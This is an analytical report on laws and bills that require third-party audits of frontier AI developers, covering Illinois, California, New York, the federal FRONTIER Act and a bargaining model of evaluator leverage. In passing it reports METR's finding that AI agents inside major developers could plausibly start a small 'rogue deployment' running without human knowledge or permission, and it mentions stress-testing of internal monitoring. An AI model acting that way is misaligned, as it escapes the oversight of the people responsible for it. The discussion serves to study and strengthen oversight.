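Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The Act gives the auditor no say in the redactions.

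The state has no clear right to the unredacted report. The developer must give the agency and the attorney general access on request, but the same clause allows the same redactions. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports and the auditor's working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them, so the legislature evidently expected that it might, perhaps through a lawsuit. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, so it should still exist if the attorney general seeks it.

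The Act sets no deadline for completing the audit. A developer must retain an auditor annually from January 2028, but the 30 days begin only when the developer receives the report, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Developers can release new models before the audit is complete.

### An adverse report as evidence

An auditor's finding that a developer broke its framework has no automatic legal effect. The Act does not require the developer to fix the problem, reply in writing or delay a release. But a developer that breaks its framework commits a violation that carries a civil penalty, and the auditor's report gives the attorney general a signed account of the breach.

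Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside group will test each new flagship model before release, but the developer releases a model when the group has completed only half of its tests. The auditor would list this as a material deviation, and the developer would have to send the report to the attorney general within 30 days. The attorney general could then sue over the breach, and also over a misleading statement if the developer had told the public that it followed its framework. The Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a developer that repeated the claim after reading the audit would struggle to use this defence.

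The attorney general would still have to prove the breach in court, and the developer could make that difficult in several ways. It could redact the details of the deviation as trade secrets, although it would have to justify the redactions. It could write a framework so vague that hardly anything counts as a breach. It could also weaken a commitment before acting against it, which the Act allows as long as the developer publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

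Fines depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. A public finding that a company broke its safety commitments may well cost it more than the fine, particularly if it sells to governments or large businesses.

The emergency management agency has one enforcement power of its own, which does not cover the audit. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing an annual disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. After a hearing, the agency can charge the developer $1,000 for each day that the statement is missing or false.

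### Support and opposition

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill had sponsors from both parties and passed the Senate 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House 110 to 0 six days later. The House made no amendments, so the Act contains the audit and penalty clauses as the Senate approved them. Daniel Didech, the bill's chief House sponsor, had also introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a separate bill that combined audits of large frontier developers with child-protection rules for chatbots.

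Pritzker presented the Act as a substitute for federal action. The Daily Herald quotes him as saying that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation, but that many of them are "captive to special interests" that profit from the lack of regulation. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI transparency laws, advised on the wording of the Illinois bill. The group's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's accounts. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example also shows the weakness of the comparison, since the risk to Andersen's reputation did not stop it from approving Enron's accounts.

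Opposition centred on the audit requirement. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* reported after the vote that it "remains contentious among some industry groups". Legislators in New York removed audits from earlier bills shortly after similar objections, which may have contributed to the removal.

The Act requires Illinois to designate any federal law, regulation or guidance that is substantially equivalent, and a developer can then comply with that instead. To qualify, the federal rule must require independent third-party audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. Congress could still preempt the entire Act, in which case this condition would not matter.

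### Earlier audit clauses in California and New York

Illinois adopted an audit requirement after two larger states had tried and failed to do so. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September without singling out the audit. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security.

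Newsom then convened a group of experts, who viewed audits more favourably. The group's final report recommended third-party audits and called independent risk assessment essential for aligning commercial incentives with public welfare, as MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reported in June 2025. California nevertheless enacted SB 53 that autumn without an audit requirement. The law requires a large developer to state in its transparency report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, but the developer may lawfully report that none were involved. This duty gives evaluators some publicity for their work, and perhaps embarrasses a company that uses none, but it does not require developers to give evaluators access to their models.

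New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a similar history. An early version in the State Senate required an annual independent audit from the day the law took effect. The auditor would have had access to unredacted materials, and the state could have read the report with only the redactions that federal law required. This would have given the state more access to the report than the Illinois Act does. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

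A coalition letter reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* listed the annual audits among the bill's "unworkable burdens" on developers. Legislators removed the audit requirement before they passed the bill in June 2025, so it was not in the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). Some legal commentary, such as Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, wrongly describes annual audits as part of the signed Act. Kilpatrick's piece cites the earlier version of the bill.

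The signed version still had other provisions that would have helped evaluators. It barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the attorney general seek an injunction. An adverse evaluation could have been evidence in such a case, before or after the release. The signed version also required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them.

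Hochul had agreed with legislators to amend the Act after signing it, and in early 2026 they repealed the whole text and replaced it with one modelled on California's law. The replacement bill in the New York State Assembly drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the power to seek an injunction and the duty to keep replicable test records. It also cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The only remaining provision on evaluators, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, is a California-style duty for developers to disclose how far evaluators were involved, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

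The Illinois legislature adopted most of this compromise, including the fines, and added the audit requirement it lacked. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the California and New York laws have no equivalent requirement. Illinois therefore has the strongest audit duty but the weaker fines of the 2026 compromise, and no state now combines an audit duty with higher fines, as the early RAISE bill proposed.

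### New York's second attempt

Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored RAISE, tried to restore outside checks in May 2026 with a new bill, S10373. It would require large frontier developers to hire a "third party verifier" every year (New York State Senate, 2026). Comparing the bill with the Illinois Act on the five questions from the start of this discussion shows how they differ.

| Question | Illinois Act | New York bill S10373 |
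|---|---|---|
| Who can secure entry? | The developer must admit an auditor but chooses which one. | The developer chooses, from 2029 only among verifiers that the state has accredited. |
| Who sets the scope? | The Act sets the subject and the report's contents. The developer sets security rules, and the contract settles the rest. | The bill sets the subject. State regulations would set the level of access and the report's minimum contents. |
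| Who controls publication? | The developer redacts the report and publishes it with a summary. | The verifier publishes a summary. The state can inspect the full report. |
| Who can replace the evaluator? | The developer, every year and without giving reasons. | The developer, though the state could add rules to protect independence. |
| What must follow a finding? | Publication within 30 days. The attorney general may sue. | A public summary within 60 days. The attorney general may sue. |

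The New York bill would fix several weaknesses of the Illinois Act. It would make any breach of the verification section punishable, including a refusal of access, so the attorney general would not have to argue about what counts as an audit. The verifier would have to check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements matched the findings. The verifier would also have to point out where a framework was too vague to assess. That criticism would be published, but the bill would not force the company to write a clearer framework.

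Accreditation could help or hurt evaluators. The state could revoke the accreditation of a verifier that lacked independence, and could bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs at a frontier developer for a period afterwards. Both powers would make it harder for developers to find a verifier that would defer to them. But badly designed requirements could exclude small specialist groups in favour of large firms that are better at handling paperwork.

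Like the Illinois measure, the bill is limited to compliance. It does not require the verifier to test a model, require developers to hold a release until the report is done, or give the verifier a right to sue. The Senate referred the bill to the Internet and Technology committee on the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by late July, according to FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026). The New York State Assembly sent its version to its science and technology committee, and that version had not become law either. The legislature's two-year term ends with 2026, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in January if it has not passed by then.

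### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

California has started regulating auditors before requiring any frontier developer to be audited. Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy, *Senate Bill No. 813*, 2026) concerns *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies that government recognises as competent to assess AI systems. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. The state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for the organisations' expertise, methods and independence, and convene working groups to identify safety standards.

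The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, as the bill's source, meaning the group that proposed it. The January version would have created a state commission for AI standards. A later analysis, the California State Assembly's *SB 813*, defined two kinds of audit that IVOs could carry out. One checks whether an AI system or model complies with state law, and the other assesses it against an "advanced safety standard". The second could go beyond the Illinois audit, because a demanding standard would let an assessor judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, as well as whether the company followed its own rules.

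The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as enacted on the same day. According to CIO Dive, the law includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The Transparency Coalition reports that it prohibits unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting an AI audit. An earlier version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), set minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute.

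Neither California law requires OpenAI or Anthropic to admit an evaluator. The laws could still affect the Illinois audits, because both companies are based in San Francisco and may insist that auditors read sensitive documents there. An auditor working on a California site may need to register in the state, depending on how broadly it applies the ban. Recognition as an IVO could also help an auditor show the competence that Illinois requires. For a California-based group such as METR, the register could be a minor formality or a real burden, depending largely on whether the state treats model evaluation as a form of audit.

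Virginia does not yet license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and developers there have no duty to hire an evaluator. The Transparency Coalition reports that HB 797, enacted in 2026, directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how Virginia could license IVOs through an existing or new agency, and to recommend legislation. Legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

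## The proposed federal system of licensed verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill numbered H.R. 9925, would go further than any state law. The Commerce Department would license private bodies to judge whether the largest developers control catastrophic risk well enough. If one of these bodies reported an imminent danger from a model, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model. The bill would also displace the Illinois audit law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, but Congress has not passed it.

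### Two layers of outside review

The bill classifies a developer of frontier models as "large" if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A developer is "very large" if they took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Because of the spending test, a start-up that has spent $2 billion but sold only $100 million of products would need a federal audit, although Illinois would exempt it.

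Every large developer would have to publish a frontier AI framework and hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with that framework. Much of this matches the Illinois Act, including the rules on competence, financial interests and note-taking. But the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not pass by promising almost nothing. The auditor could also request access to staff and systems, not just documents. The penalty for refusing access would be up to $1 million for each day the violation lasts, whereas it is uncertain whether refusal is punishable in Illinois.

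A very large developer would have to undergo this audit and also retain a licensed IVO for ongoing assessment. The IVO would judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are adequate, both for internal use and for release. If a framework requires a test too easy to reveal anything, the auditor need only confirm that the company ran it, but the IVO would have to decide whether the test was adequate. The bill does not expressly require an IVO to test models itself. But an applicant for a licence must submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and the access clause covers "systems", so an IVO whose approved plan relies on testing could insist on running tests.

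The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the IVO would have access to unredacted materials "at any time". The bill would require "timely access upon request" to whatever is "reasonably necessary", which leaves more room for argument. Developers could impose only "narrowly tailored" security restrictions, and the IVO would have to report any material limit on its work.

| Question | Annual compliance audit | Assessment by a licensed IVO |
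|---|---|---|
| Who can secure entry? | The developer must admit an auditor but chooses which one. | The developer must admit an IVO but chooses among those with a licence. The government can order extra assessments. |
| Who sets the scope? | The bill limits the audit to compliance with the framework. | The bill, federal rules and the IVO's approved plan. The IVO decides how often to report, with a minimum of every six months. |
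| Who controls publication? | The developer redacts the report and publishes it within 30 days. | The developer redacts the public version, but the government gets the full report when the developer does. |
| Who can replace the evaluator? | The developer, without giving reasons. | The developer, unless federal rules restrict this. The government can also revoke the licence. |
| What must follow a finding? | Publication. Federal and some state officials may sue over a breach. | A written reply from the developer and, for imminent risks, referral to the Secretary of Commerce. |

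The power to order extra assessments would matter most after an incident. After the Hugging Face break-in, the government could have ordered an assessment with broader access than OpenAI gave METR, if OpenAI met the "very large" thresholds.

An IVO that finds a deficiency must recommend corrective actions. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do, and the IVO has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. The government receives the opinion within 30 days of the original report. This improves on the Illinois Act, which requires no reply. However, no clause clearly obliges the developer to carry out the recommendations, so it could reply that it disagrees and will do nothing. The public would see a redacted version of the original report, but the bill does not require the developer to publish the IVO's opinion of its reply.

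Both layers depend on what the company has written down and what its staff are willing to say. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill requires developers to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but not to log safety decisions as they make them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, criticises the bill for dropping the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft. Employees could report incidents to the government confidentially, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing them.

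### Licences, fees and independence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. Each applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the detailed rules, including those on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure.

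The developer then picks a licensed IVO. The bill does not say who pays the IVO, but presumably the developer does, since it must "retain" the IVO. The ban on fees that depend on results appears only in the compliance audit section, so it would apply to IVOs only if the Under Secretary extended it to them. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin says that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). An IVO that earned most of its income from two or three of them could hardly be independent of the industry in any ordinary sense.

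The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, barriers to entering the market and anything that threatens their independence. The office could alert Congress if two deferential firms captured the market, but it could not revoke their licences.

The revocation rules give IVOs a reason to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fall short of the required standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO that approves a dangerous model to please a client therefore risks its business. IVOs might also protect themselves by listing so many deficiencies that any later failure is bound to be among them.

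The proposal's liability rules work less well. An IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This protects an IVO that misses a danger but may not protect one that raises a false alarm, because the developer would be suing over lost revenue, not a catastrophe. An IVO would probably want its contract to cover that risk, and the developer would have to agree.

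METR or Apollo Research could take part without becoming an IVO, since an IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. Subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the IVO. Depending on their wording, those rules could exclude METR because it has used free computing credits.

The IVO requirement might never take effect. Existing very large developers would have to retain an IVO within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing one with capacity to take on work, but the bill sets no deadline for that first licence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the implementing office's only basis in the bill is a single line in the definitions. The bill also provides no budget for licensing. It lets the Under Secretary charge developers for registration, but only enough to cover the cost of the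 register.

### The benchmark of acceptable mitigation

An IVO must assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both.

Suppose a model is expected to produce $300 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe that would cost $20 trillion. The expected loss is $200 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if a $1 billion safeguard could cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.1%, because the test compares total benefits with total risk, regardless of whether the developer could cheaply reduce the risk further. A developer can therefore justify more danger by predicting more benefits, and the bill does not specify whether the developer's own profits count as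 benefits.

Nobody can estimate these quantities with much confidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. This uncertainty gives an IVO a lot of discretion in applying the benchmark, but also gives the developer plenty of grounds to dispute an unwelcome conclusion. Federal rules on the minimum content of assessments could narrow the range of defensible answers.

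### From a private finding to a federal order

An IVO may refer any breach of the verification rules to the US Attorney General and to participating state attorneys general. It must report to the Secretary of Commerce if it determines that a model falls short of the benchmark in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".

1. The IVO refers the matter as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours of its determination at the latest.
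2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, deployment or internal use. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that the danger leaves no time. The order lasts at most 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
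4. The Secretary may issue a final order with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

A company that violates an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates one faces up to ten years in prison. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

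The developer can challenge a provisional order in court before the final order only on constitutional grounds. Once the final order is issued, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The developer can ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

This is the only process so far in which a private evaluator's finding could lead to a model's suspension within days. The weak point is the second step, because the Secretary would not have to act on a referral, reply to it or explain a refusal. The Secretary would have to tell Congress about every order, but not about referrals that did not lead to one. State attorneys general who have opted in would also receive referrals and could make a refusal politically awkward, although they could not suspend the model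 themselves. The bill makes this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so if the Secretary declined to act, no other federal agency could step in on that ground.

The reach of the bill's emergency section depends largely on the word "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to the Illinois one and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Read literally, "imminent" covers a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, even if nobody is known to be trying, because the risk is present even if an attack is years away. But the section is about emergencies, and its orders expire after weeks or months, which suggests that the harm itself must be close. An evaluator could rarely prove that, since it tests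 what a model can do and seldom knows what anyone is planning.

The text seems to support the literal reading slightly better, but a Secretary who did not want to act could adopt the other reading. The model would then stay on the market even if the IVO had found that its risks outweighed its benefits.

### What would happen to state laws

The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party auditing, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Act as targets. A state could argue that an obligation already in force is not "new", but the bill's ban on enforcing such laws weakens that argument. The bill would block New York's S10373. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 would probably survive, because they regulate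 verifiers and auditors and do not require developers to hire them.

The bill would give evaluators broader access, raise penalties and give a regulator the right to read full IVO reports. It would also widen the definition of reportable incidents to include "loss of control" of a model even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would plausibly have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours. State attorneys general could still sue for penalties and injunctions under the federal rules, although a federal suit over the same violations would take priority.

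Under the bill, states could no longer adopt stricter audits if the federal ones proved weak, and preemption would start before the federal duties. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, it would preempt the Illinois audit duty six months before that duty was due to begin. The first federal audits would not be due until June 2028, and the IVO requirement would start after that. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it a "bold bet" to displace state laws when the federal replacement might not survive review.

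### Prospects after the November elections

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no further action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that no AI bill from the summer had reached the House floor. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, so any of the details above may change. The July bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

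Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the direction of AI policy as unclear, partly because incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI panel that might take over their work. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that the administration favours light regulation and could veto any bill. If every member voted and every Democrat were in favour, overriding a veto would still take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

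The bill has support from companies it would regulate. MLex (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic want Congress to set national audit standards. For them, one federal standard would replace a growing number of state ones.

Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have banned states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour groups. The FRONTIER Act preempts fewer kinds of state law, but its preemption has no expiry date. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and forbid them to deploy an advanced model until they had complied.

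## The view that a legal mandate gives evaluators standing

Many supporters of these laws admit that the drafting has flaws, but argue that even an imperfect mandate improves an evaluator's position because a developer can no longer lawfully refuse all outside scrutiny. Evaluators and nonprofits that want auditing to become a profession make this argument, and some developers now agree.

### Who wants a mandate

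Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the IVO model, argued for this view in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026). She wrote that METR, Apollo Research and similar groups "survive on whatever access they can negotiate".

METR's account of its own work supports her. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any of them could leave the pilot silently, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn.

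METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The need for good relations with companies influenced METR's judgment calls, as it did in its later work at OpenAI, and also shaped the design of the pilot.

Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites METR's report as a reason for Congress to require third-party evaluation. METR itself has asked for less. In March 2025 it advised the US government to require external oversight of developers' safety and security plans above some threshold of scale. METR has also said that whether it expands its auditing capacity would depend partly on a government mandate for access.

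FAR.AI, which tests how well models' safeguards resist attack, took a blunter position in September 2026, when it signed a coalition letter to Senate leaders. The letter, posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), criticizes voluntary commitments for reaching only as far as companies allow and says that auditing "must be both mandatory and conducted independently".

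*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed work on this side and one of the more cautious. Its co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, though this does not imply that their employers agree. Brundage and colleagues describe a direct mandate as a hedge in case pressure from customers and insurers proves too weak, and warn that it could burden innovators without making anyone safer. They do not recommend a particular statute. Their firm recommendation is that governments require audits of the AI they buy.

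Miles Brundage, the lead author, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he writes that it aims to make auditing "effective and universal". AVERI calls the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal to date, in a statement included in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But it wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

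### Candour without losing access

A developer that dislikes a critical report can currently stop working with evaluators altogether. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may lead evaluators to soften their conclusions. They add that auditors in other industries face similar pressure, which mandatory audits, standard terms and regulatory oversight partly relieve.

If a law requires an outside assessment every year, the developer cannot escape scrutiny by ending its relationship with one evaluator. Supporters conclude that evaluators no longer have to be less candid to keep their access. Their best example of scrutiny without a mandate is the Hugging Face break-in. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. The experts want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with groups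 like METR, which would rely on the agency's legal power rather than have their own.

Almost any mandate requires developers to have an evaluator, though the EU code, for example, makes an exception for those that search for one and fail to find one. A particular evaluator may still risk losing the work by being candid, because the developer may be free to hire a different one. A bargaining model below tests this part of the argument.

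### The same burden for every competitor

Outside evaluation takes time and exposes weaknesses, so a company that volunteers for it may give an advantage to rivals that do not. Brundage and colleagues found that Meta, Mistral and xAI had worked with outside assessors less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic. A mandate would remove the advantage of avoiding evaluation.

This probably explains much of the developers' support. According to the law firm Akerman, Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said that the Illinois law would help "establish a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules that include independent assessment and evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). These companies may also support mandates because they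 expect the audits to be easy.

Any mandate places the same duty on every company it covers (perhaps a dozen for the Illinois mandate, by Akerman's estimate), but the burden can still differ between them. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that the lightest kind of audit they propose would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the next level $1 million or more. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue. Delay and embarrassment could hurt it far more, and both depend on how deep the evaluation goes. If the law leaves depth to the contract, one developer can buy a shallow assessment while its rival undergoes a thorough one.

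### A written record

A developer can easily ignore an evaluator's private warning and later forget it, but a signed report is harder to ignore because other people can act on it. A regulator can ask why the developer released the model anyway, and directors who have read the report cannot easily claim they weren't warned.

A report could help either side in court. Brundage and colleagues note that the legal standard of care for AI is unsettled, and that a credible audit can show a company took reasonable precautions. By the same logic, a report whose warnings the company ignored would help anyone suing it for negligence. Private parties cannot sue under the Illinois Act, but Akerman says it is unclear whether they could use a violation to support another claim, for example under consumer protection law.

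Insurers might react fastest to an adverse finding. Some already exclude AI-related harms from their policies because they cannot estimate the risk. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers lack a trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic risks, and that independent verification would provide one. An insurer that read an adverse finding could raise its premiums or refuse cover without waiting for a regulator. But it would have to see the finding first, and a developer could redact the important parts.

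Because evaluators already write reports under voluntary arrangements, a mandate adds something only if it specifies what the report must contain and who receives it. For example, the Illinois attorney general gets a redacted copy, while the federal bill would give the government an IVO's full report. The record should also include refusals of access. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor should draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds information without good reason, as financial auditors do.

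### Steady demand for expertise

Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people to do this work on frontier AI, including 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Supporters expect a legal requirement to increase that number. Hadfield thinks licensing verifiers would draw investment and talent into measurement, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the Illinois Act a "much-needed catalyst" for auditing expertise and standards.

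Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. That is fair in 2026, but the audits do not start until 2028. The more serious doubt is about which expertise the money will pay for. According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which also objects to AI companies evaluating themselves, suggested that auditors could come from the Big Four accounting firms or the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that includes METR. An accounting firm could carry out a compliance audit without employing anyone who can test a model.

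The sums may also be smaller than supporters hope. If a dozen companies each paid $1 million for an annual audit, the Illinois market would be worth $12 million a year. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. It would receive none of the audit fees under its current policy of accepting no funding from AI companies. But fees have an advantage over donations because they recur for as long as the law is in force.

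Any mandate that repeats every year creates demand, but who benefits depends on how the law defines a competent evaluator. The EU code and the federal IVO system are more likely than the Illinois audit to result in paid model testing.

### A simple bargaining model

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose an evaluator will not sign its report unless it gets ten more days with a model. The developer can agree, replace the evaluator, or do without one. Let *N* be the cost to the developer of having no evaluator, and *R* the cost of replacing this one. A developer that wants to minimise its costs agrees only if the ten days cost less than both. The most that the evaluator can extract is therefore the smaller of the two:

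*leverage* = min(*N*, *R*)

A mandate raises *N* by the penalty that the developer expects to pay. It may leave *R* exactly where it was.

How far *N* rises depends on the size of the penalty. The table compares the maximum penalties for a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion (about $55 million a day), counting one euro as one dollar.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue | Time to earn it |
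|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| Federal bill, 30 days of refusing access | $30 million | 0.15% | 13 hours |
| Federal bill, a year of refusing access | $365 million | 1.8% | 7 days |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

The first Illinois fine is no larger than the estimated price of a mid-level audit, so a developer that cared only about money might pay the fine instead, at least once. The EU's maximum fine is far larger but less certain to apply, because a developer can argue that it met its duties under the Act without using an outside evaluator. The table omits the federal bill's larger penalty for violating an emergency order, which does not help secure an evaluator's access.

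This example assumes that, without any mandate, having no evaluator would cost the developer $5 million in lost trust. Illinois's mandate adds $1 million to that cost if the state always wins its maximum first fine. The federal bill adds $30 million if the developer holds out for 30 days and hiring nobody carries the same daily penalty as refusing access. The EU's mandate adds $60 million if there is a 10% chance of the maximum fine. The last two rows show the evaluator's leverage if it is cheap or expensive to replace.

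| In millions of dollars | No mandate | Illinois | Federal bill | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of having no evaluator (*N*) | 5 | 6 | 35 | 65 |
| Leverage if replacement costs 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leverage if replacement costs 40 | 5 | 6 | 35 | 40 |

If the ten extra days would cost the developer $10 million, the evaluator that is cheap to replace does not get them under any of these laws. The evaluator that is expensive to replace gets them under the federal bill or in the EU, but not in Illinois. The Illinois result depends on counting only the fine. If a public lawsuit also cost the developer $20 million in lost contracts, *N* would rise to $26 million, and the expensive evaluator would get the ten days there. The cheap one would still have only $2 million of leverage.

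Events in 2026 roughly fit this pattern. AISI looked replaceable in September, when comparable American organisations received Claude Mythos 5.1 before launch but AISI did not. METR seems harder to replace. Its August report on OpenAI's agents was unflattering, yet METR lists a later project, published in October, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. No law required OpenAI to allow this. But METR had drafted the August report with future access in mind, so this doesn't show that METR would have kept its access after a harsher report.

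In the model, an expected benefit of mandates can also reduce an evaluator's leverage. Steady demand is supposed to create more evaluators, which makes each one cheaper to replace. If large firms entered the market and the cost of replacing METR fell from $40 million to $2 million, its leverage in the EU example would fall to $2 million, less than the $5 million it had before there was any mandate.

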